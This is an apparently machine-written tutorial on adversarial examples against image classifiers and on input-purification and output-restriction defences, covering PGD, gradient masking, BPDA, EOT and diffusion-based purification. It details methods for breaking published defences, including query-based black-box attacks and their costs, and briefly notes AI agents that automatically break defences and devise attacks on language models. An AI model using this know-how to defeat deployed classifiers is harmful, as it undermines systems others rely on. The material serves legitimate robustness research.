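# Defending against adversarial examples by cleaning inputs and restricting outputs

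## Adversarial examples and what the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker can change a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Audio, text and malware classifiers have the same weakness. Researchers have proposed defences for more than a decade, with poor results. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

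The best-tested defence is to retrain the model on adversarial examples. Two other kinds of defence leave the model unchanged. Purification passes each input through a generative model, the purifier, which should remove the attacker's alteration before the input reaches the main model. Output restriction withholds, rounds or distorts the scores that a service returns, so that an attacker learns less from each query.

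### Budgets

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a definition that most of the field shares. A classifier $g$ computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and its label is the class with the highest score. Take an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. Another image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

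$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z - x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^n .$$

The last condition requires $z$ to be a valid image, with all $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, and $p$ determines how we measure it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

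A typical $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255. Image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. This budget is the convention for CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and often for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the convention is 0.3, or 30% of the range, because people can often still read a digit under that much noise.

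The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms allow different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use for the same data. But an attacker could use that whole $\ell_2$ budget to change a single value by half its range, which an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 forbids. Robustness under one norm therefore doesn't imply robustness under the other.

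Both are crude proxies for whether a person would still give the same label. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers face no such limit. They defend the convention on the grounds that a model which fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

### Searching for an adversarial example

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the true label $y$, and it repeats one step:

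$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The attacker moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and then $\Pi$ clips any value outside the budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes one large step of this kind. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. It runs two self-tuning versions of PGD and two attacks of other kinds, and counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds.

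Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also used PGD as a defence. Their adversarial training runs the attack during training and fits the model to the resulting images. Few other methods have worked as well, but someone has to train the network that way, and Mądry and colleagues found that the network needs considerably more capacity than one that only has to classify clean images.

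That is difficult for anyone who downloaded a finished model, or who lacks the training data or the computing resources. Purification and output restriction both leave the existing model $f$ unchanged. Purification puts a purifier $g$ in front of it, making the system $f(g(x))$, and output restriction puts a filter $h$ behind it, making the system $h(f(x))$. In principle, the operator can add either one in an afternoon and remove it if it causes trouble.

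### What the attacker knows

PGD as described needs the gradient, and the attacker needs the model to compute it. How much of the system the attacker has access to is part of what researchers call the threat model.

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model and the defence in full. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values that will be drawn. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the defence, so they craft adversarial examples against $f$ alone and hope that these still work when $g$ is added. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers.

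Grey-box tests, in which the attacker has the network but not the defence, make input cleaning look more effective than it is. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested simple transformations such as cropping and smoothing in this setting, and with the better ones the network classified up to 50% of adversarial images correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the same defence with full knowledge of it and reduced accuracy to 0%. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

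For black-box attackers, the form of the answer matters a great deal. With scores, an attacker can nudge the image in random directions, watch the score of some class rise or fall, and so estimate the gradient without ever seeing the model. With only a label, most nudges change nothing visible. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured the difference on an ImageNet classifier, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and the harder goal of forcing one particular wrong label:

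| What the service returns | Attack success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

(The last row covers 100 images, the others 1,000.) Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition, charged about $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 with full scores and $6,500 with labels alone. Restricting the output to labels therefore made the attack over 200 times more expensive but barely less successful. It also does nothing against a white-box attacker, who has a copy of the model and can compute the scores directly. Proponents of purification often say that it works even against white-box attackers.

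### When the attacker's gradient is wrong

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Running AutoAttack, or PGD with default settings, against a new purifier doesn't count, because neither was designed for that purifier. Even a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack may fail to break a defence that can be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the defences they selected from leading conferences, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation by their inventors.

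The commonest reason for such failures is gradient masking: the defence spoils the gradient that the attacker follows, while the adversarial examples stay where they were. A toy case shows how little it takes. Consider a classifier with a single pixel value $x$ as its input and two classes, cat and dog. The cat score exceeds the dog score by

$$m(x) = 10{,}000 \times (0.52 - x).$$

The image shows a cat and has $x = 0.50$, and the budget is 8/255, or 0.031. Here $m = 200$, so the classifier gives "dog" a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability, so it is also zero. PGD starts at 0.50 and is still there after a thousand steps, so it misses the adversarial example at $x = 0.53$, which is within the budget and which the classifier labels "dog".

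Dividing both scores by 10,000 doesn't change the classifier's decision on any input, since the larger score is still the larger. But $m$ is now 0.02, the dog probability is 0.495, and the gradient is large enough for PGD to follow. With steps of 2/255, PGD crosses 0.52 on its third step. The rescaling alone reduces measured robustness from perfect to zero.

This happened with a published CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested using two versions of PGD that differed mainly in the loss. The model still classified 89.48% of the images correctly when the attack used cross-entropy, but 0.00% when it used a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scores. Both attacks used the same images and the same perturbation limit of 8/255.

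Scale is only one way to lose a gradient. Athalye and colleagues sort the causes into operations that have no usable derivative (rounding, for instance), randomness, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back. They found masking of this sort in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference. Purifiers are prone to all of it, since many of them are random and run a network over and over. Where the derivative is missing, an attacker can use a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass, a technique called BPDA. Against randomness the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). If $r$ stands for the random numbers that the defence draws, the attacker averages the gradient over $n$ separate draws:

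$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[f_r(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

A gradient from one random draw mostly reflects effects specific to that draw. Averaging gradients over several draws tends to cancel these effects, leaving a direction that works against the model whatever the draw. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and reduced the accuracy of all nine randomised models they tried to below the published robust accuracy, by more than ten percentage points in seven cases.

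### Warning signs

A reader can often spot masking from a paper's own results. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- Raising the budget does not raise the attack success rate.
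- Accuracy does not fall to zero when the budget grows without limit.

The one-pixel classifier shows the last three symptoms. Random guesses within its budget would hit a "dog" about 18% of the time, while PGD stays at 0.50 however large the budget is. The last symptom is the strongest evidence of a flawed evaluation, because a sound evaluation can't produce it. An attacker with an unlimited budget can swap in a picture of something else. Even an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guess at a grey square.

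SABRE, an input-cleaning defence presented at a major security conference in 2024, had a reported accuracy of 92.66% at that budget. On speech commands, it was also more accurate under PGD (95.68%) than under no attack (83.57%). Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the results to the evaluation code, which applied BPDA to a cleaning step that was already differentiable and so replaced a good gradient with a bad one. Correcting that one line reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 0%. SABRE's developers revised the code three times, and another one-line change broke each revision.

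Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because some masked defences show none of the five symptoms, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examine the attack instead, with six automatic indicators that its optimisation has failed. Researchers still routinely make the comparison with a gradient-free attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used it to expose masking in one type of classifier. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that no single procedure yet covers every kind of system, and also points to wrong gradients in tests of diffusion-based purifiers.

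AI agents can now carry out some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a group of agents together broke 37% of real-world defences and 87% of simplified, exercise-style ones. The agents in *Claudini*, a 2026 paper on attacking language models, devised new attack algorithms.

### Reading the figures

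Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified version within its budget. The two don't always sum to 100%, because attackers usually start only from inputs that the model classifies correctly. For example, Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 87.14% of clean images correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its attack success rate on the images it gets right is 1 − 44.04/87.14, or 49.5%, whereas subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives 56%.

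Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. For the same network, AutoAttack's gradient-free attack gives 53.10% when run alone, while the original evaluation gave 47.04%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also stresses how much results depend on the attack's configuration. Two defences are comparable only when tested with the same budget, norm, data, underlying model and attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, fixes most of these by scoring its CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with AutoAttack, and it treats adaptive attacks as a necessary complement. For randomised purifiers, results also depend on how many random runs each image gets and whether a single failure among them counts as a break, which papers do not always state.

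## Cleaning inputs with GANs, autoencoders and energy-based models

The case for purification starts from the claim that natural images form a thin subset of pixel space. Most points in that space look like television static. Researchers describe the images that a camera or a pen might produce as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, but a few properties such as slant and stroke width account for much of the difference between one 7 and another. A classifier is trained only on images on or near this surface, so its behaviour elsewhere is largely accidental. If adversarial examples lie just off the surface, a model of natural images could move them back to where the classifier is reliable.

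Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, found some support for the idea that adversarial images lie off the surface formed by natural images. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and compared the probabilities it assigned to clean and altered images. Changes of up to 8/255 consistently lowered the probability, whichever attack produced them. But random noise of the same size lowered it too, and an ordinary network still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 0% of the images altered by an iterative attack. Being off the surface is therefore not enough to make an image adversarial. The direction of the change also matters, so a purifier has to remove changes in the harmful directions in particular.

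### Three ways to project an image

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used an autoencoder, a network that converts an image $x$ to an internal code and reconstructs the image from it. They trained it on clean images $X$ to minimise the average reconstruction error,

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \|x - ae(x)\|_2 .$$

At test time, MagNet first measures the reconstruction error of the incoming image. A large error suggests that the image is far from the surface, and a detector rejects it. For MNIST, Meng and Chen set each detector's threshold to reject at most 0.1% of clean images. If the image is accepted, MagNet passes the reconstruction $ae(x)$ to the classifier instead of $x$. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for $x$ and $ae(x)$, which can differ sharply even when the two images are very similar.

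Meng and Chen's main tests, which they call black-box, assumed an attacker who knew the classifier but not MagNet's parameters. They reported over 99% accuracy on MNIST against nine of the ten attacks, and between 76% and 100% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results could exceed the classifier's 90.6% accuracy on clean images because Meng and Chen counted rejecting an adversarial example as a correct decision. MagNet reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 86.8%.

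PixelDefend searches for a likelier image near the input. Its generative model, a PixelCNN, goes through the image row by row and predicts each pixel value from all the earlier ones, so the probability of a whole image is a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Ideally, the purifier would find the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input:

$$\max_{x^*} \; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}} .$$

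An exact search is intractable, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the image less probable, so Song and colleagues used a greedy procedure. For each pixel value in turn, the PixelCNN assigns probabilities to the 256 possible values, given the choices made so far, and the procedure picks the most probable one within 16 of the original. If the original value is 120, for example, the candidates run from 104 to 136.

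PixelDefend improved accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the 70% also relied on an adversarially trained classifier. With an ordinary classifier, accuracy was 46% against the strongest attack tested and 85% on clean images, down from 92%. Most importantly, the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the cleaning step.

Defense-GAN projects more literally. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator $G$ that turns a short vector $z$ of random numbers into an image, which a second network tries to tell apart from real ones during training. The set of all images that $G$ can produce, its range, serves as the model of the surface. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, search for the closest image in that range,

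$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 ,$$

and classify $G(z^*)$. The search is gradient descent on $z$, and because it easily gets stuck, they run it from several random starting points. The main tests used 200 steps and ten starts. With a single start and 100 steps, accuracy on clean MNIST digits was only 64%, whereas with 20 starts it was 97.5%.

The number of steps has a less obvious effect. These are their figures for a classifier trained on the original digits, with ten starts and a one-step black-box attack at a budget of 0.3:

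| Gradient steps | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.4% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 95.6% | 89.1% |
| 400 | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| 1,600 | 99.7% | 90.1% |

More steps make the reconstruction more faithful, which keeps helping on clean digits. Beyond a point, though, the search also starts to reproduce the attacker's changes. The best number of steps therefore depends on an attack the operator hasn't seen yet.

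In white-box tests on MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracies of 91.6% to 98.9% with their defence and 1.7% to 33.1% without it. Two of the three attacks took a single gradient step. They had also retrained the defended classifiers on the GAN's reconstructions, which removes some of the appeal of a defence that leaves the model unchanged.

### Getting a gradient through the purifier

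An attacker can use existing methods such as PGD against MagNet, because its autoencoder is an ordinary differentiable network and can be treated as one model with the classifier. Meng and Chen found that accuracy fell to about 0% when the attacker knew the autoencoder. To hide which autoencoder was in use, they trained eight different ones and picked one at random for each test. They reported about 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who had all eight but optimised against only one.

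That 81% mostly reflects how often the attacker guessed the wrong autoencoder. Accuracy was zero when the defense used the autoencoder the attacker had guessed and about 92% when it used another, and seven-eighths of 92% is 81%. An attacker can respond by attacking many autoencoders at once. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders and searched for the smallest change that fooled all of them and their detectors. They then tested the altered images on a MagNet whose weights they had not used. The attack produced a chosen wrong label for 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average $\ell_2$ change needed was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an undefended classifier.

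PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are harder to differentiate through. PixelDefend picks the top entry from a list thousands of times in a row. Song and colleagues attacked a differentiable version of the whole system, but the gradient vanished during backpropagation and the attack returned the original images unchanged. They took this as evidence that such adversarial examples are hard to find. Computing the exact gradient for Defense-GAN requires backpropagating through all 200 steps of its inner search, which Samangouei and colleagues presented as a source of resilience.

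BPDA avoids the problem. Write the purified image as $u = g(x)$, and let $v$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $u$, which is easy to compute because it involves only the classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker wants is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^\top v, \qquad v = \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\big|_{u = g(x)} ,$$

where $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input. This matrix is the only troublesome part. But a purifier is supposed to return nearly the same image, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the identity function has the identity matrix as its derivative. Replacing $J_g(x)$ with that matrix leaves just $v$. In practice, the attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, adds a step in that direction to the unpurified version, and repeats.

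A made-up derivative can be more useful to an attacker than the true one. Suppose a purifier rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Its true derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the input. Yet raising the input by 0.3 raises the output by 0.3, and the identity function, whose derivative is 1, follows the same trend.

A small calculation shows when the substitution works. If the attacker takes a short step $\alpha v$, the loss of the real system changes by approximately

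$$\alpha \, v^\top J_g(x)\, v .$$

This is positive whenever the purifier passes on at least part of a change in the direction $v$. For purifiers that jump, like the rounding one, the same holds for the average slope over a longer step. The identity therefore approximates a purifier well when the purifier makes small corrections, but poorly when it erases or reverses the attacker's step, or redraws the image so heavily that the output hardly depends on the details of the input. Even when the approximation works, the attacker uses part of the budget on changes that the purifier will remove, so BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with a good exact gradient. A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

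The stand-in should replace the purifier only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it on the forward pass as well made the attack on PixelDefend completely ineffective. With the real purifier on the forward pass, they reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9%, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. An adversarially trained classifier was no more robust with PixelDefend than without it.

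Defense-GAN held up better. Its original evaluation had a clear warning sign, because over 90% of MNIST digits survived a white-box attack with no limit on the size of the change. With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 55%, which refuted the original figures but did not fully break the defence. They give their maximum $\ell_2$ change as 0.0051 after dividing by the number of pixels, which is about 4.0 in the ordinary units of the previous section and large for a 28 × 28 image.

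### Wrong answers inside the generator's range

Missing gradients are a practical obstacle for attackers, but better attacks can overcome it. Projection would have a problem even with a perfect purifier, because the classifier makes mistakes on the surface as well as off it.

Suppose that near a clean image $x$ the generator's range is flat, with $k$ dimensions in a pixel space of $n$. Let the columns of $U$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span it. A perfect projection then turns an altered image $x + \delta$ into

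$$g(x + \delta) = x + U U^\top \delta .$$

The projection removes only the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to the range. If $\delta$ is random noise, this is most of it. With $k = 100$ and $n = 784$, the projection keeps on average 13% of the squared length. But an attacker can choose a $\delta$ that lies entirely within the range, and the purifier will keep all of it.

Athalye and colleagues demonstrated this by searching over $z$ instead of over pixels:

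$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)) .$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original digit, and the loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier mislabels the image. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search passes through the generator only once per step, so no gradient vanishes. It succeeded on every digit, taking less than a minute for each, with an average $\ell_2$ change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. A perfect projector would return all of these images unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them.

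The real Defense-GAN, however, uses gradient descent that is imprecise enough to move such images to another point, where the classifier is often right again. Some of its robustness therefore came from this imprecision. A later revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) fully circumvented Defense-GAN with an attack that searches for pairs of images within the generator's range. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also lists the defence as broken. Adversarial training on the attack's image pairs raised robust accuracy on MNIST from 91.88%, the best earlier result, to 96.26% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5.

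A smaller range would contain fewer of these errors, but it would also lose detail that the classifier needs. Defense-GAN already loses such detail on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. With 200 search steps and ten starts, a classifier trained on the original pictures correctly labelled 83.7% of clean pictures after Defense-GAN had processed them, compared with 97.1% for MNIST digits. Increasing the search to 1,600 steps raised the Fashion-MNIST figure to 91.3%, so the shorter search had been losing information that distinguishes the garments. Samangouei and colleagues made no robustness claim for CIFAR-10, where the images vary far more.

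A purifier can enlarge the perturbation it is meant to remove. Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN, a network trained to turn adversarial examples back into clean images in one pass. The average $\ell_2$ distance between their adversarial examples and the original images was 4.3 before purification and 5.8 after. APE-GAN darkened faint lines that the attack had added.

### From a projection to a long random walk

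All three purifiers look for one nearby image, and an attacker can plan for where the search will end. Energy-based purification replaces the search with a long random process. An energy-based model assigns each image a number $U(x)$, its energy, which is low for likely images:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-U(x)}}{Z} .$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and is impossible to compute in practice. But the purifier needs only the gradient of $U$, in which $Z$ doesn't appear. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, purify an image by repeating the Langevin update

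$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k) + \tau\, \xi_k ,$$

where $\xi_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step moves the image slightly towards lower energy and then shakes it at random. They used $\tau = 0.01$ and 1,500 steps. Without the pull of the energy, the noise alone would build up to a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{1500} \approx 0.39$ for each pixel value, which is twelve times the usual budget of 8/255.

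If the process ran forever, the result would no longer depend on the starting image, so the image's original content would be lost along with any adversarial change. The defence relies on an intermediate period, when the fine detail has been erased but the image still belongs to its original class. On CIFAR-10, up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000. Hill and colleagues also had to change how they trained the model, because the usual method produced oversaturated images on long runs. Adversarial images had only marginally higher energy than natural ones, which suggests that the defence works more by erasing detail than by lowering energy.

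Random purification makes the predicted label random too. When Hill and colleagues averaged the classifier's outputs over about ten purification runs, the label for some images still varied, but with about 150 runs it was consistently correct. They therefore defined the defended classifier as the average output over all possible runs and approximated it with 150. Each run takes 1,500 steps, so a single prediction requires 225,000 evaluations of the energy gradient.

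This defence kept 84.12% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.30% for the classifier alone. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 78.91% when the attacker ignored the purifier. It fell to 54.90% when the attacker used BPDA, with the identity standing in for the purifier in the backward pass, and EOT over 15 runs. Hill and colleagues compared this with 45.8% for Mądry's adversarial training, and called their method the first to secure an ordinary classifier after training. The comparison favours the purifier, because only the attack on the adversarially trained network used exact gradients.

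Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, cut the number of steps by orders of magnitude. They train a network $s$ to estimate the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which statisticians call the score (unrelated to a classifier's class scores). Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a clean image $x$ to get $\tilde{x}$, and then minimises

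$$\left\| \tilde{x} + \sigma^2 s(\tilde{x}) - x \right\|^2 .$$

The network thus learns which way to move a noisy image to recover the clean one. The purifier uses it in the same way. It first adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the incoming image $x'$, then follows the score for a few steps with no further randomness:

$$x_0 = x' + \varepsilon, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s(x_{t-1}) .$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, eight times the attacker's budget, and is meant to mask the adversarial change. It also makes the image resemble the network's training images. Yoon and colleagues reported average accuracy over ten runs of 86.14% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under BPDA with EOT at a budget of 8/255.

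Without the initial noise, their defense had 76.87% accuracy under BPDA, apparently better than with it. But an attack that estimated the gradient only from queries reduced accuracy to 47.6%. A black-box attack had beaten a white-box one, so BPDA had been following a poor gradient. With the noise restored, the query attack was weaker than BPDA, leaving 80.80% accuracy, but this doesn't show that BPDA had become accurate. *PurSAMERE* (2026) identifies another weakness in following the score, which is that the process can stop wherever the score is zero, including at saddle points of the probability and places where the network's estimate is wrong.

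Researchers therefore first tested the robustness of both methods with an attack that treats the purifier as the identity function. That approximation is least convincing for processes like these, which add noise many times larger than the adversarial perturbation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) later used full gradients and found substantial vulnerabilities in both energy-based and diffusion-based purifiers.

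## Cleaning inputs with diffusion models

Since 2022, most new purifiers have used diffusion models, the generative models behind many image generators. Like the purifier of Yoon and colleagues, they rely on the fact that a network that learns to remove Gaussian noise also learns how to change an image to make it more like a natural one. A diffusion model learns this for a range of noise levels, from faint grain to pure static.

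### How a diffusion model works

The noise comes from a fixed procedure with nothing to learn. At each of many small steps, it shrinks the image's pixel values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. The steps combine into one formula for the noisy image at time $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon .$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image and $\varepsilon$ contains one standard Gaussian number for each pixel value. As $t$ increases, $a_t$ falls from 1 to almost 0, so the image fades until almost only noise remains.

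During training, a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the time, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

$$\left\| \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \right\|^2 .$$

Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the original in a single step:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}} .$$

Under heavy noise, many different originals could have produced the same $x_t$. A network that minimises squared error returns roughly their average, which is a blur. To get a sharp image, the standard sampler, DDPM, works backwards in small steps:

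$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\; z .$$

The number $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that the forward procedure adds at step $t$, and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Each backward step removes some predicted noise and adds some new noise. Another common sampler, DDIM, leaves out the fresh noise, so its starting point fully determines the result.

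### DiffPure

An image generator starts from pure static. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start from the incoming image instead and add only a limited amount of noise. Their method, DiffPure, has a noise level $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (static). It takes the incoming image $x'$ to that level in one jump,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{a(t^*)}\, x' + \sqrt{1-a(t^*)}\;\varepsilon ,$$

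then runs the reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0 and passes the result to the classifier. Nie and colleagues used diffusion models that other researchers had already trained. They divided the time from 0 to 1 into 1,000 steps, so purifying at $t^* = 0.1$ runs the network 100 times.

Their argument for adding noise compares two populations, clean images with distribution $p$ and adversarial images with distribution $q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily someone could tell samples of one from samples of the other. Nie and colleagues prove that it falls as the noise increases:

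$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = -\frac{\beta(t)}{2}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_t} \left\| \nabla \log p_t(x) - \nabla \log q_t(x) \right\|^2 \le 0 .$$

The divergence stops falling only when the two distributions are identical. With enough noise, an adversarial image should therefore resemble a clean one with the same noise added, and the diffusion model's reverse process should turn it into a natural image. But the theorem doesn't specify how much noise is enough. The result is also less specific to diffusion than it looks, because applying the same random process to both distributions can never make them easier to tell apart, even if that process is useless for purification.

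### What the noise hides

A calculation for CIFAR-10 shows how much of an adversarial change survives. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, and the standard schedule adds noise at the rate $\beta(t) = 0.1 + 19.9\,t$. At $t^* = 0.1$,

$$a(0.1) = \exp\left(-\int_0^{0.1} (0.1 + 19.9\,s)\, ds\right) = e^{-0.1095} \approx 0.896 .$$

The noisy image is therefore $0.947\,x' + 0.322\,\varepsilon$. On this scale, a budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or 0.063, and the forward process shrinks it to 0.059. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.322, more than five times as large, so nobody could tell from a single noisy pixel value whether an attacker had raised or lowered the pixel.

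An attacker changes 3,072 values at once, however. Suppose they raise or lower each one by the full budget, and write the pattern as a list of signs $s_i = \pm 1$. Multiplying each noisy value by its sign, adding up the results and dividing by $\sqrt{3072}$ leaves the noise at a standard deviation of 0.322, because independent errors partly cancel. The attacker's changes all add up in the same direction and shift the total by

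$$0.059 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 3.3 ,$$

which is about ten standard deviations. Someone who knew the clean image and the pattern could detect it with an error rate below one in a million. In the terms of the theorem, the KL divergence between the two noisy versions of this image is about 52, compared with 0.5 for two Gaussians that are one standard deviation apart.

So the noise hides each pixel's change but not the pattern. A pattern that survives the noise won't necessarily fool the classifier, since a random pattern of the same size would survive just as well and do little harm. But the noise alone can't remove the attack, so the denoising network has to distinguish the pattern from the image's content. An attacker who knows the network can look for patterns that it treats as content.

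Hiding the pattern itself would take far more noise. Reducing the shift to one standard deviation would require a $t^*$ of about 0.5, which leaves the image with only 28% of its contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.96.

### Choosing the noise level

More noise also erases more of what the classifier needs. Nie and colleagues state this cost in a second theorem, which bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. For an alteration $\delta$ it has the form

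$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1}\; C_1 + \gamma\, C_2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*} \beta(s)\, ds ,$$

where $C_1$ depends on the number of pixel values and $C_2$ on the network. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, so the bound is smallest at $t^* = 0$, when there is no purification at all. It describes the cost of noise but can't show any benefit. It is also loose: for CIFAR-10 at $t^* = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the middle term alone is about 27, while the alteration can't be longer than 3.5.

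Operators choose the noise level by experiment. Nie and colleagues found that as $t^*$ rises, accuracy on clean images falls steadily, while robust accuracy first rises and then falls. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, they set $t^*$ to 0.1 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 0.075 against $\ell_2$ attacks. For ImageNet, they used 0.15.

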